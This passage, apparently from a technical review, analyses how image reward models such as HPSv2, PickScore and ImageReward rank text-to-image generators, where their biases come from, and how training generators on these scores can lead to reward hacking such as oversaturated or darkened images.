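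The paper reports 0.8222 for HPSv3. Ten generators make 45 pairs, and 37/45 is 0.8222. Eleven make 55 pairs, and the nearest possible value without ties is 45/55, or 0.8182. It doesn't explain why one generator would be missing.

With ten generators, HPSv3 orders 41 pairs as people do and four the other way. The published correlations imply similar counts for the other scorers:

| Scorer | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the human order, of 45 | Approximate 95 percent interval for Spearman |
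|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.30 | 0.16 | 26 | −0.41 to 0.78 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 0.64 | 37 | 0.27 to 0.94 |
| PickScore | 0.81 | 0.63 | 36, with one tie | 0.37 to 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 39, with one tie | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| HPSv3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 41 | 0.76 to 0.99 |

HPSv3 gets only two more pairs right than HPSv2. PickScore beats ImageReward on Spearman's correlation but not on Kendall's, because Spearman's penalises one large misplacement more than several small ones. Ma and colleagues also report the normalised squared error, on which the aesthetic predictor comes second, ahead of HPSv2.

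The intervals in the last column come from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3) for n generators. For PickScore, r = 0.81 gives z = 1.127. With ten generators the standard error is 0.378, so the interval for z runs from 0.386 to 1.868, which converts back to correlations from 0.37 to 0.95. With eleven generators the interval would be only slightly narrower, from 0.41 to 0.95. The method is less accurate for rank correlations than for ordinary ones, and the true intervals for rank correlations are somewhat wider.

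The intervals show how much a correlation might change with a different set of ten generators. They overlap a great deal, but the scorers could still differ in quality, because all of them ranked the same generators and some of the effect of that choice would be common to all their correlations. A fair comparison would look at the generators they order differently. HPSv2 and HPSv3 have a net difference of two pairs, which could come from moving one generator by two places.

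CLIP score is clearly the weakest of the five, matching the human ordering on 26 of the 45 pairs of generators. A scorer that could recognise only the worst generator and ranked the other nine at random would get 27 right on average, because it would get all nine pairs that include the worst generator and half of the remaining 36. CLIP score reverses 19 of the human orderings and HPSv3 reverses four, so the two must disagree with each other on at least 15 pairs.

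Ma and colleagues report that PickScore works well for weak generators but has trouble with mid-quality ones. They also report that HPSv2 gives the same score to Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev, so it can't help a developer choose among them.

With 45 independent generators, the interval for a correlation of 0.79 would be much narrower, from 0.65 to 0.88. The systems in Kirstain and colleagues' test share four underlying generators, so the real interval is wider by an unknown amount.

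### Random errors average out, but a bias does not

HPSv2 chooses the preferred image in only 65.3 percent of the pairs in the HPDv3 test set, yet it gets 39 of 45 pairs of generators in the right order. Ranking generators is easier because a scorer can be wrong on many prompts as long as its mistakes don't favour one generator.

Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's on 55 percent of prompts, and a scorer matches them 65 percent of the time, with its errors spread at random. The scorer favours A when it is right about a prompt on which A is better, or wrong about one on which B is better:

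0.55 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.515

The scorer therefore favours A on 51.5 percent of prompts. The order is correct, but A's lead over an even split shrinks from 5 points to 1.5. In general, a scorer with accuracy a multiplies the lead by 2a − 1, which is 0.3 here.

A smaller lead takes more prompts to detect. With n prompts, the standard error of the scorer's result is about 0.5/√n. The lead of 0.015 reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about 4,300 prompts. People's own choices, at one vote per prompt, would reach it at about 380. The scorer needs eleven times as many prompts, but a computer can score thousands of images cheaply.

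Now suppose the scorer also has a slight liking for something about B's images, such as their colours, and this shifts three percent of all its choices from A to B. It then favours A on only 48.5 percent of prompts. The table shows how likely it is to put A ahead in each case:

| Prompts | Random errors only (percent) | With a three-point bias towards B (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 38 |
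| 1,000 | 83 | 17 |
| 4,300 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| 12,000 | over 99.9 | under 0.1 |

Adding prompts makes the ranking more certain, even when the bias has reversed it. With this bias, a benchmark of 12,000 prompts, like Ma and colleagues', would produce the reversed ranking with great confidence.

Preference accuracy can't reveal this problem. A scorer that is right on 62.3 percent of the prompts where people prefer A, and on 68.3 percent of those where they prefer B, is still right 65 percent of the time overall. But it favours A on only 48.5 percent of prompts, so it ranks the generators in the wrong order. If the bias shifts choices from A to B only where the scorer had previously been wrong, accuracy even rises from 65 to 68 percent, but the ranking still reverses.

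ImageReward and PickScore are a possible example of the loose connection between judging image pairs and ranking generators. PickScore is seven points more accurate than ImageReward on the HPDv3 test pairs, but the two order almost the same number of generators correctly.

A scorer's bias is most likely to reverse a ranking when people only slightly prefer one generator to the other. If the scorer is 65 percent accurate, a three-point bias is enough to reverse any human preference weaker than 60–40. It would not reverse a 70–30 preference for generator A, which would still get 53 percent of the scorer's choices. This fits the documented cases, in which nearly every scorer identifies the worst generator and most disagreements are about the stronger ones.

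The number of prompts helps to distinguish random error from consistent error. In Xu and colleagues' test, CLIP score puts DALL·E 2 ahead of Stable Diffusion 2.1 by 0.2684 to 0.2683, and another 100 prompts could easily reverse that order. On the HPDv3 benchmark, CLIP score reverses the human ranking of 19 pairs of generators, but each average covers thousands of prompts, so random error is a much less likely cause. Most of those reversals must come from a consistent difference between what raises CLIP score and what people prefer, unless the human ranking is itself unreliable.

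## Why do the reward models disagree with one another?

Two scorers that each match people's choices on 65 percent of image pairs could agree with each other on anything from 30 to 100 percent of those pairs. They agree on all of them if they make exactly the same mistakes. If they never make the same mistake, one is wrong on 35 percent of the pairs, the other is wrong on a different 35 percent, and they agree only on the remaining 30. For two scorers with accuracies a and b, both at least 50 percent:

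a + b − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

If their errors are independent, they agree on ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the pairs, which is 54.5 percent here.

Real scorers will probably agree more often than that, because some of their errors are cases where the annotator voted with the minority. Suppose people split 75–25 on every pair, and each scorer independently picks the more popular image 80 percent of the time. Each scorer then matches a random annotator on 65 percent of pairs (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), but the two scorers agree with each other on 68 percent (0.8² + 0.2²).

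*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. HPSv2 matched human raters on 82 percent of 500 pairs, and PickScore matched them on 80 percent. The two models could therefore agree with each other on as few as 62 percent of the pairs or as many as 98 percent.

Researchers usually report how often each scorer matches people, and rarely how often two scorers match each other. An experiment in the ImageReward paper allows a rough estimate. Xu and colleagues had three scorers each pick the best of 64 images for a prompt, then measured the picks with ImageReward and with human votes:

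| Who picked the image | Mean ImageReward score | Wins against an unselected image (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 0.11 | |
| HPS | 0.63 | 67.2 |
| PickScore | 0.70 | 72.2 |
| ImageReward | 1.34 | 73.3 |

Choosing images with PickScore raises their ImageReward score 49 percent as much as choosing them with ImageReward itself, and choosing with HPS raises it 42 percent as much. If the scores for a prompt's images follow a joint normal distribution, these fractions estimate each scorer's correlation ρ with ImageReward. Two scorers with correlation ρ rank a random pair of images the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which gives about 66 percent agreement between PickScore and ImageReward and 64 percent between HPS and ImageReward. A second set of prompts gives nearly the same results. The estimates apply to images from one old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and agreement would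 be higher on pairs with an obvious winner.

People liked PickScore's picks almost as much as ImageReward's, although ImageReward scored its own picks far higher than PickScore's. Some of that gap must be luck, since the highest of 64 noisy scores is usually an overestimate. Some of it may also reflect qualities that ImageReward weights more heavily than people do.

### The annotators and their instructions

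*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) points out that HPSv2 and PickScore start from the same network. Yet each beats the other on the test set from its own dataset. The cause must be the training data or the details of training. The two datasets differ in who chose between the images, what rules they followed and what images they saw.

To isolate the effect of who the raters are, two groups would have to judge the same images. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2026) did this on a small scale, comparing a subset of AI researchers' ratings with those of college students. The correlation between the groups ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the quality they were rating, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70. The two groups had broadly similar tastes, but neither is much like contractors who follow a rulebook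 or users who judge images made from their own prompts.

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the image users preferred in Pick-a-Pic often has better details but matches their prompt less well than the one they rejected. In the VisionReward study, Xu and colleagues examined 10,000 Pick-a-Pic choices on 18 narrower qualities and found biases on several of them, though they measured these qualities using their own model's answers.

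Annotators' instructions are a plausible cause of disagreement, but the evidence for their effect is weak. Ban and colleagues write that ImageReward emphasizes the match with the prompt more than PickScore does because its annotators rated that match. However, the annotators' rules usually put fidelity and harmlessness first. Tests on different kinds of prompts show that ImageReward does follow the prompt more closely than PickScore, but this could be due to its network rather than its annotators' instructions.

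### The images they compared

Yuan and colleagues trained inpainting generators on images that HPSv2 or PickScore had selected. The generators trained with HPSv2 made brighter, busier and more vivid pictures. To find out why, the researchers took 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training dataset and had GPT-4 rate the images. These are the average leads of the preferred image over the rejected one:

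| Dataset | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that HPSv2 learned from its data to give vivid, complex images higher scores, and that PickScore gives them lower scores. The table supports the first claim better than the second. If preferred and rejected images are equally bright, a scorer should learn to ignore brightness, not to favor dim images. Ba and colleagues also observed that a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with PickScore produced more detailed images, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for simple ones.

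HPSv2 could have learned to favour vivid colours even if no annotator cared about them. Many pairs in HPD v2 combine images from a strong and a weak generator. If the stronger generators also make more vivid images, vividness helps to predict the winner, and the network will learn to reward it. In Pick-a-Pic the two images are usually closer in quality, so vividness predicts the winner less well. Two groups of annotators with identical preferences could therefore produce reward models that score images differently. Comparing the colours of preferred and rejected images from the same generator would show how much of HPSv2's bias towards vivid colours arose this way.

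### What the networks can perceive

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve automatic metrics on 2,400 images from T2I-CompBench++. This benchmark checks whether generators get details such as the colours, positions and numbers of objects right, and includes human ratings of the images. The table shows each scorer's rank correlation with those ratings. The last column gives the best correlation among all twelve metrics, some of which use a model that answers questions about the image.

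| Kind of prompt | CLIP score | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.58 | DA Score, 0.77 |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.52 | ImageReward, 0.52 |
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.73 | ImageReward, 0.73 |
| Positions in two dimensions | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.39 | VQAScore, 0.53 |
| Positions in three dimensions | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.40 | DSG, 0.43 |
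| Non-spatial relations | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.51 | HPS, 0.54 |
| Number of objects | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.48 | TIFA, 0.53 |
| Complex prompts | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.42 | VQAScore, 0.64 |

HPS is the best metric for prompts about non-spatial relations, such as a man holding a guitar, while ImageReward is best for shape and texture. But HPS leads ImageReward by only about 0.02 on non-spatial relations and on both kinds of position. That lead could be luck, because if the images divide evenly among the eight kinds of prompt, each correlation comes from about 300 images and has a standard error of roughly 0.05. ImageReward's lead on colour, texture and complex prompts is much larger and is unlikely to be luck.

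ImageReward's result for colour may be due to its BLIP network, which can compare individual words with parts of the image. CLIP represents the whole prompt as a single vector, which could blur the difference between a red cube on a blue sphere and a blue cube on a red sphere. Another metric, B-VQA, uses a BLIP model to answer questions about each object separately, and its correlation on colour is 0.61, close to ImageReward's 0.58.

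The network can't be the only cause of the disagreement, because PickScore and HPS both start from versions of CLIP and still differ greatly on shape and on positions in three dimensions. PickScore has a lower correlation than CLIP score on seven of the eight kinds of prompt. Training on users' choices may have made its scores depend more on how an image looks and less on whether it matches the prompt. The images come from generators released in 2023 or earlier. Kasaei and colleagues cite the original HPS, so the results may not apply to HPSv2.

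### Lower scores for detailed images

A picture always contains more than its prompt describes. Ba and colleagues argue that CLIP penalises this extra content, and they approximate its score as

CLIP score ≈ shared / √(prompt × (shared + extra))

where "prompt" is the amount of information in the text, "shared" is the information that the image and the text have in common, and "extra" is everything else in the image. Take a prompt with 10 units of information. A plain image that shares 8 units and adds 8 gets 8/√160, or 0.63. A detailed image that shares 9 units and adds 21 gets 9/√300, or 0.52, although it follows the prompt better. The formula illustrates the argument by analogy with cosine similarity and is not a derivation of how CLIP behaves.

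To test the idea, the researchers had a language model add detail to 800 prompts, and six generators made images from both versions. For four of the generators, the average scores changed as follows when the prompt was more detailed:

| Generator | CLIP score | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.027 | −0.266 | −0.294 | +0.285 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.064 | +0.411 |
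| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | −0.014 | −0.041 | −0.022 | +0.225 |
| FLUX.1-dev | −0.007 | −0.015 | −0.122 | +0.204 |

HPSv2 also gave the detailed images slightly lower scores. Many of the drops are small. If PickScore's published values are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.122 means that about 53 percent of people would choose the plainer image.

The aesthetic predictor also uses CLIP's image encoder, but it ignores the prompt, and its scores rise for all six generators. CLIP's image encoder can therefore detect the added detail. The penalty seems to arise when a scorer compares the image with the text. Because CLIP score, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all have this penalty, they disagree with the aesthetic predictor more than with one another.

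The penalty may still be stronger in some scorers than in others. When Ba and colleagues tested newer, detailed images against the ones Pick-a-Pic users had preferred, PickScore chose the newer image 75.4 percent of the time, ImageReward 58.0 percent and CLIP score 52.8 percent. PickScore and ImageReward must therefore disagree on at least 17.4 percent of these pairs. The newer images' better quality probably outweighed the penalty in most cases.

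The penalty is less clearly a mistake. People did not vote on the images from the 800 prompts, though Ba and colleagues had experts check a sample of the detailed prompts and images against their requirements. Someone who asks for a minimalist green triangle probably doesn't want an ornate background.

### Which qualities drive people's judgments

Parthasarathy and colleagues asked raters to compare images from 14 open generators on six qualities (aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and the presence of the requested objects) and then overall. The overall rating correlated strongly with every quality except the presence of the requested objects.

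One possible reason is that modern generators rarely leave out an object, so the images in a pair seldom differ on this. But GPT-4o's ratings agreed with people's more closely on objects than on any other quality, which suggests that raters did see real differences and gave them little weight. The same person also rated all the qualities of a pair, and a rater who likes an image overall may mark it up on everything, which would inflate the correlations.

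The language models in the study, which are now old, weighted the qualities differently. The overall ratings from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were related to aesthetics, but Claude's were also closely related to whether the objects were present. The overall ratings still correlated with people's, at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.41 for Claude, so a judge can predict people's choices moderately well while relying on different qualities.

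The reward models give only one score, so Parthasarathy and colleagues could test them only on the overall rating. HPSv2 and ImageReward both had a correlation of 0.398 with people's ratings, and PickScore had 0.498. HPSv2 and ImageReward could still score images very differently, because two scorers that each have a correlation of 0.398 with the same ratings can have any correlation with each other from −0.68 to 1.

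### One quantity with errors, or several quantities?

The scorers might all be estimating the same thing, overall appeal, with different errors. Or each might measure its own mixture of qualities. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) describes the standard Bradley–Terry score as a mixture of this kind:

score = w₁ × beauty + w₂ × match with the prompt + …

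Two scorers that use weighted sums can disagree without making any random errors. Suppose one gives beauty a weight of 0.7 and the match to the prompt 0.3, and the other reverses the weights. If differences in the two qualities are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the scorers will disagree on 24 percent of pairs. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't require a weighted sum, since a neural network can combine qualities in other ways, and the HPD v2 rule that the prompt decides only close calls isn't a weighted sum.

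Opposite tastes and random errors could each produce the 24 percent agreement rate, so the rate alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Yuan and colleagues got good results by averaging the ranks that nine scorers gave each image, but that doesn't distinguish them either, because averaging would cancel both opposite tastes and random errors.

ImageReward predicts human ratings better than PickScore in a test of how well images match their prompts, but worse in a test of overall appeal. In the first test, T2I-CompBench++, ImageReward has the higher correlation with human ratings on all eight kinds of prompt, and on colour its correlation is more than twice PickScore's. On the overall ratings that Parthasarathy and colleagues collected, PickScore leads by 0.10, which is probably not due to chance because it comes from at least 1,200 ratings. If both scorers measured the same quantity,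 the one with smaller errors should be more accurate in both tests. The reversal is what one would expect if ImageReward gives more weight to the prompt and PickScore to appearance, though the two tests also use different images, which leaves some room for other explanations.

If HPSv2 and PickScore measured the same quantity with unrelated errors, a generator trained on PickScore's choices should also tend to improve on HPSv2. In the inpainting experiments, this happened for FLUX.1 Fill but not for BrushNet, which makes more vivid images. Training BrushNet on PickScore's choices lowered its HPSv2 score on both benchmarks, from 27.51 to 27.32 on one and from 23.08 to 22.93 on the other. This suggests that the two scorers score vividness differently, and that the difference matters most for a generator whose images are already vivid. The drops are small, though, and training can change an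 image in ways that neither scorer rewards.

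## What happens when a generator is trained to raise one score?

A scorer can correctly rank every image a generator normally makes and still be a bad guide for training it. Suppose those images differ only in colour saturation, x, which ranges from 0 to 1. People like more saturation up to a point, so an image's appeal is 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1. The scorer has instead learned 2x − 0.5x², which peaks at x = 2. Both formulas rise from 0 to 1, so the scorer ranks every pair of these images as people do, and its preference accuracy is 100 percent.

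Training changes the generator and can push x beyond 1. As x goes from 1 to 2, the score rises from 1.5 to 2 while the appeal falls from 1 back to 0. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score keeps rising while the images stop improving or get worse. A ranking test uses images made by existing generators, whereas training searches for any image with a high score, including images that the scorer overrates.

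### Choosing the best of many images

A milder version of this search is to leave the generator unchanged, make many images from one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose score and appeal follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. The top-scoring image out of 100 is then, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in score but only 1.25 above it in appeal. The other half of its lead in score is random error, which reduces the gain in appeal but does not reverse it. People should still like the image better than a typical one, and they should like the best of 10,000 even more, at about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in appeal.

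The experiments with selection mostly fit this pattern. In 2023, Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore and CLIP to select from 100 images per prompt, and people preferred PickScore's selection to CLIP's in 71.3 percent of cases. With 100 prompts, the standard error is at most about 4.5 points, so the advantage is clear.

Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 for a longer search. Several generators each make images for a prompt, and the generator with the highest average score then makes a batch of images in each of several further rounds. HPSv3 selects the best image from each batch. People preferred HPSv3's selections to ImageReward's in 87 percent of cases, and selecting by PickScore gave oversaturated images. If each scorer also chose the generator, some of HPSv3's advantage could come from that first choice. But the oversaturation shows that a scorer's bias can become visible even without training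 a generator on its scores.

### Training FLUX.1 on HPSv2

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, trained FLUX.1-dev to raise its score on HPSv2.1, a version of HPSv2, and compared several training methods. ReFL and DRaFT calculate how small changes to the generator would change the score, then adjust the generator to raise the score. DanceGRPO generates a group of images for each prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Direct-Align and SRPO are the researchers' own methods.

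Ten trained annotators and three experts did the human evaluation, which used 500 prompts with five annotators per prompt. The last column shows how often they rated an image "excellent" overall, the highest of four grades. GenEval is a benchmark that checks images for the requested objects, colours, counts and positions.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Rated excellent (percent) |
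|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 0.668 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 29.4 |

The first four methods all raised HPSv2.1. They also raised PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in the training. If PickScore's values are on the Bradley–Terry scale, its gain under ReFL means that about 58 percent of people should prefer the new image. But the share of excellent ratings fell under all four methods.

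The drops are small. The fall from 5.3 to 3.1 percent under ReFL would be nearly four standard errors with 2,500 independent ratings per method. But ratings of the same image are not independent, and with only 500 independent ratings the fall would be less than two standard errors. DRaFT's fall is well within the noise. The ratings are therefore moderate evidence that people liked the images less, and stronger evidence against the large improvement that three rising scores would suggest. Shen and colleagues also describe visible faults in DanceGRPO's images, such as excessive gloss and highlighted edges.

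In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with the same generator. They trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with a method that, like DanceGRPO, compares images within a group. Their rewards included HPSv2 and UnifiedReward, a newer scorer. They tested the results on GenEval and their own benchmark, UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts with one to five yes-or-no checks each.

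| Reward used in training | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor | UniGenBench (percent) | GenEval (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP score | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 61.8 | 64.9 |
| UnifiedReward | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates from pairwise comparisons | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 | 69.5 | 70.5 |

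When a generator was trained with HPSv2 as the reward, its HPSv2 score kept rising, but its images became severely oversaturated around training step 160. The three scorers held out from training also rated the generator higher than they had before training, but its scores on both prompt-following benchmarks fell.

Those benchmarks can miss reward hacking too. Training on UnifiedReward gradually made the images unnaturally dark, yet every number in its row of the table is higher than before training. Checks for objects and colours are a poor test of whether a picture is too dark. The researchers judged that quality fell by looking at the images themselves, not by running a human preference study.

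Gemini 2.5 Pro assigns UniGenBench's scores, and it agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83 percent of 400 sampled checks. The 2.5-point drop after training on HPSv2 is small compared with the 17 percent of checks on which it disagreed, though scores on GenEval and a third benchmark, T2I-CompBench, also fell. Several researchers worked on both this study and the one by Shen and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

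### Small gaps between scores

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse partly to how the training method uses the scores. It makes eight images per prompt and converts each score r into an "advantage", which determines how strongly training makes that image more or less likely:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four images score 0.288, 0.289, 0.290 and 0.291, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images with ten times the spread, at 0.275, 0.285, 0.295 and 0.305, get the same advantages. Training therefore responds as strongly to a trivial gap as to a large one. When all the images are about equally good, the gaps between their scores may consist mostly of the scorer's errors and biases.

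Wang and colleagues' remedy, Pref-GRPO, has a vision-language model compare every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of the other images it beats. They argue that win rates vary more across the images and so give a more reliable signal.

That argument is incomplete, because the method also divides win rates by their standard deviation. Eight images in a strict order always have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however closely matched they are, so a near tie still produces full-sized advantages. Win rates do limit the influence of a single outlier. One image that scores much higher than seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65, while the winner of a strict ranking of eight gets at most 1.53.

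To separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge, the researchers converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. The images darkened much less during training. The UniGenBench score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3 percent, compared with 69.5 percent for the full method, so most of that gain came from the judge. Converting scores to win rates doesn't change their order, so if a scorer always ranks the darker of two images higher, the darkest image will still win every comparison.

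Another test added random errors by reversing each comparison with 10 percent probability. The UniGenBench score fell to 67.9 and the GenEval score only to 70.1. Training can tolerate random mistakes because they mostly cancel out over many prompts, as they do in a benchmark. Wang and colleagues describe 10 percent as roughly the usual rate of human disagreement. However, that rate implies 82 percent agreement between two annotators, which is higher than the agreement found in either ImageReward or HPD v2.

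### Training on a difference between two scores

SRPO, the method with by far the most excellent ratings, does not try to raise the ordinary HPSv2.1 score. It scores the same image twice, once with words such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with words for something unwanted, and trains on the difference. For a scorer based on CLIP, which multiplies an image vector by a text vector, this is:

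reward = image · (text with wanted words − text with unwanted words)

If HPSv2.1 adds 0.02 to every reddish image whatever the prompt, the 0.02 is in both of SRPO's scores and cancels out. But a bias that depends on the words added to the prompt remains, so if HPSv2.1 scores brown images higher when the added word is "realistic", for example, SRPO could still make images browner.

After SRPO training, the gap between the scores for "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" prompts grew from 0.463 to 0.505, while the ordinary HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.289. Annotators rated 29.4 percent of the new images excellent, compared with 5.3 percent of the old ones, a difference that the HPSv2.1 score alone would not show. They rated only 3.9 percent excellent for Direct-Align, the same method without the difference between two prompts.

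The size of this improvement depends on what the annotators had to judge. Experts from the study trained the annotators, whose criteria included realism and detail, the two qualities the researchers set out to improve. People who want a glossy fantasy illustration might see less improvement.

Shen and colleagues also ran SRPO with plain CLIP and with PickScore in place of HPSv2.1, and observed no reward hacking with any of the three. Training was faster with PickScore than with HPSv2.1 and gave similar visual quality, while CLIP improved the images less. The comparison relies largely on example images, and SRPO's training takes only about ten minutes on 32 graphics processors. The comparison shows that these scorers can be useful for training despite their biases, but not that longer training would avoid reward hacking.

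In one experiment in the same paper, PickScore did lead to hacking. A generator of this type starts from noise and removes it in steps, settling the layout first and the colour and texture later. The researchers used Direct-Align without its usual safeguard and trained three versions, one on the early steps, one on the late steps and one on all of them. For 200 prompts, annotators compared the three images side by side and marked the worst one if any looked too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. The version trained only on late steps got many more of these marks. The severity of hacking therefore depends on both the scorer and which parts of the image the training can change.

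### When a score held out from training falls

Checking a trained generator with a different scorer can be misleading. In both experiments with FLUX.1-dev, PickScore and ImageReward rose along with HPSv2 even though the images got worse. A held-out score can also fall while the images get better.

Yuan and colleagues trained two inpainting generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, on the choices of nine scorers, one scorer at a time. For each prompt, the generator made 16 images, and the researchers paired the scorer's highest-rated image with its lowest-rated one. They then trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes it more likely to produce images like the higher-rated one and less likely to produce images like the other. GPT-4 rated the results out of 100.

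| Generator | Trained on the choices of | HPSv2 | PickScore | HPSv3 | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | No one | 27.51 | 22.13 | 5.75 | 79.4 |
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 27.82 | 22.14 | 5.98 | 79.9 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 27.32 | 22.25 | 5.75 | 82.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | No one | 27.48 | 22.33 | 6.06 | 83.9 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 27.61 | 22.36 | 6.18 | 84.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 27.53 | 22.34 | 6.11 | 84.2 |

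Training BrushNet on PickScore's choices lowered its HPSv2 score and left its HPSv3 score unchanged. The training failed by those two scores, but GPT-4 rated this version highest of the BrushNet versions compared. Training BrushNet on HPSv2 raised all three scores in the table, but it raised GPT-4's rating by only 0.5 points, about as much as that rating varies when GPT-4 repeats the evaluation. For FLUX.1 Fill, whose images are plainer, training on HPSv2 worked better than training on PickScore.

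These comparisons use GPT-4 in place of human raters. It matched human raters on 86 percent of the 500 pairs mentioned earlier, which makes it somewhat more accurate than HPSv2 or PickScore but far from perfect. The study has no human comparison of the versions trained on single scorers.

Yuan and colleagues also trained on HPSv2's choices for longer and with more candidate images per prompt. The scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor kept improving, but GPT-4's rating dropped sharply in the later stages. The BrushNet images had become unnaturally vivid. Training on PickScore's choices did not cause the same decline, but the tuned learning rate for BrushNet was also 100 times lower, at 10⁻⁷ compared with 10⁻⁵ for HPSv2. Some of the difference could therefore come from the learning rates rather than from the scorers' biases.

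The two generators also responded very differently to the two scorers. GPT-4's average rating for the colours of BrushNet's images was 81.3 after training on HPSv2 and 70.6 after training on PickScore. For FLUX.1 Fill, the averages were 71.0 and 69.8. PickScore was associated with muted colours here, but it selected oversaturated images for Ma and colleagues. A scorer's bias may vary with the images, so a list of known biases is only a rough guide to what training will do.

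When the trained score rises and another score stalls or falls, the scores alone don't show which scorer is right. BrushNet's training on PickScore shows why it would be wrong to assume hacking. When both scores rise, the second adds little evidence if the two scorers overrate the same things. A check that works differently, such as GenEval, can reveal damage that preference scorers miss, but it misses things too. SRPO's GenEval result was slightly lower than the original generator's, although annotators liked its images far more. New human comparisons on images from the trained generator directly test whether people prefer them.

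### Combining scorers

Averaging several scorers should make hacking harder, because an image then has to fool most of them at once. How much it helps depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose each of k scorers has errors with variance v, and any two scorers' errors have correlation c. The errors of their average have variance:

v × (c + (1 − c)/k)

Averaging nine scorers with unrelated errors reduces the error variance to 11 percent of a single scorer's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.4, the variance falls only to 47 percent, and doubling the number of scorers to 18 lowers it only to 43 percent. Adding more scorers can't bring it below 40 percent, because all the scorers share that part of the error. A generator trained on the average then exploits mainly the shared error, since most of the rest has cancelled out.

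Combining two scorers with opposite biases can work better than the formula suggests. CLIP score tends to favour underexposed images and HPSv2.1 oversaturated ones, so adding them offsets some of each bias. In the Pref-GRPO experiments, adding CLIP score to HPSv2 brought UniGenBench back up from 58.8 to 61.8 percent, slightly above the untrained generator, and reduced but did not eliminate the oversaturation. PickScore was almost identical with and without CLIP score, at 22.61 and 22.62, so the researchers could not have detected the improvement from PickScore alone.

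Shen and colleagues object that adding scores only balances one bias against another. The biases cancel only if the weights match their sizes, which can vary from image to image. If HPSv2.1 overrates a vivid image by 0.4 and CLIP score underrates it by 0.2, giving CLIP score double weight cancels the error. If HPSv2.1 also overrates the next image by 0.4 but CLIP score underrates it by only 0.1, the same weights leave an error of 0.2.

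Yuan and colleagues' ensemble averages ranks instead of scores, so that scorers with different scales count equally. Under the same settings as in the table above, GPT-4 rated the BrushNet version trained with it 82.2 and the FLUX.1 Fill version 84.6. PickScore alone did slightly better for BrushNet, and HPSv2 alone did slightly better for FLUX.1 Fill, but each did worse than the ensemble on the other generator. The ensemble also held up better than HPSv2 in longer training.

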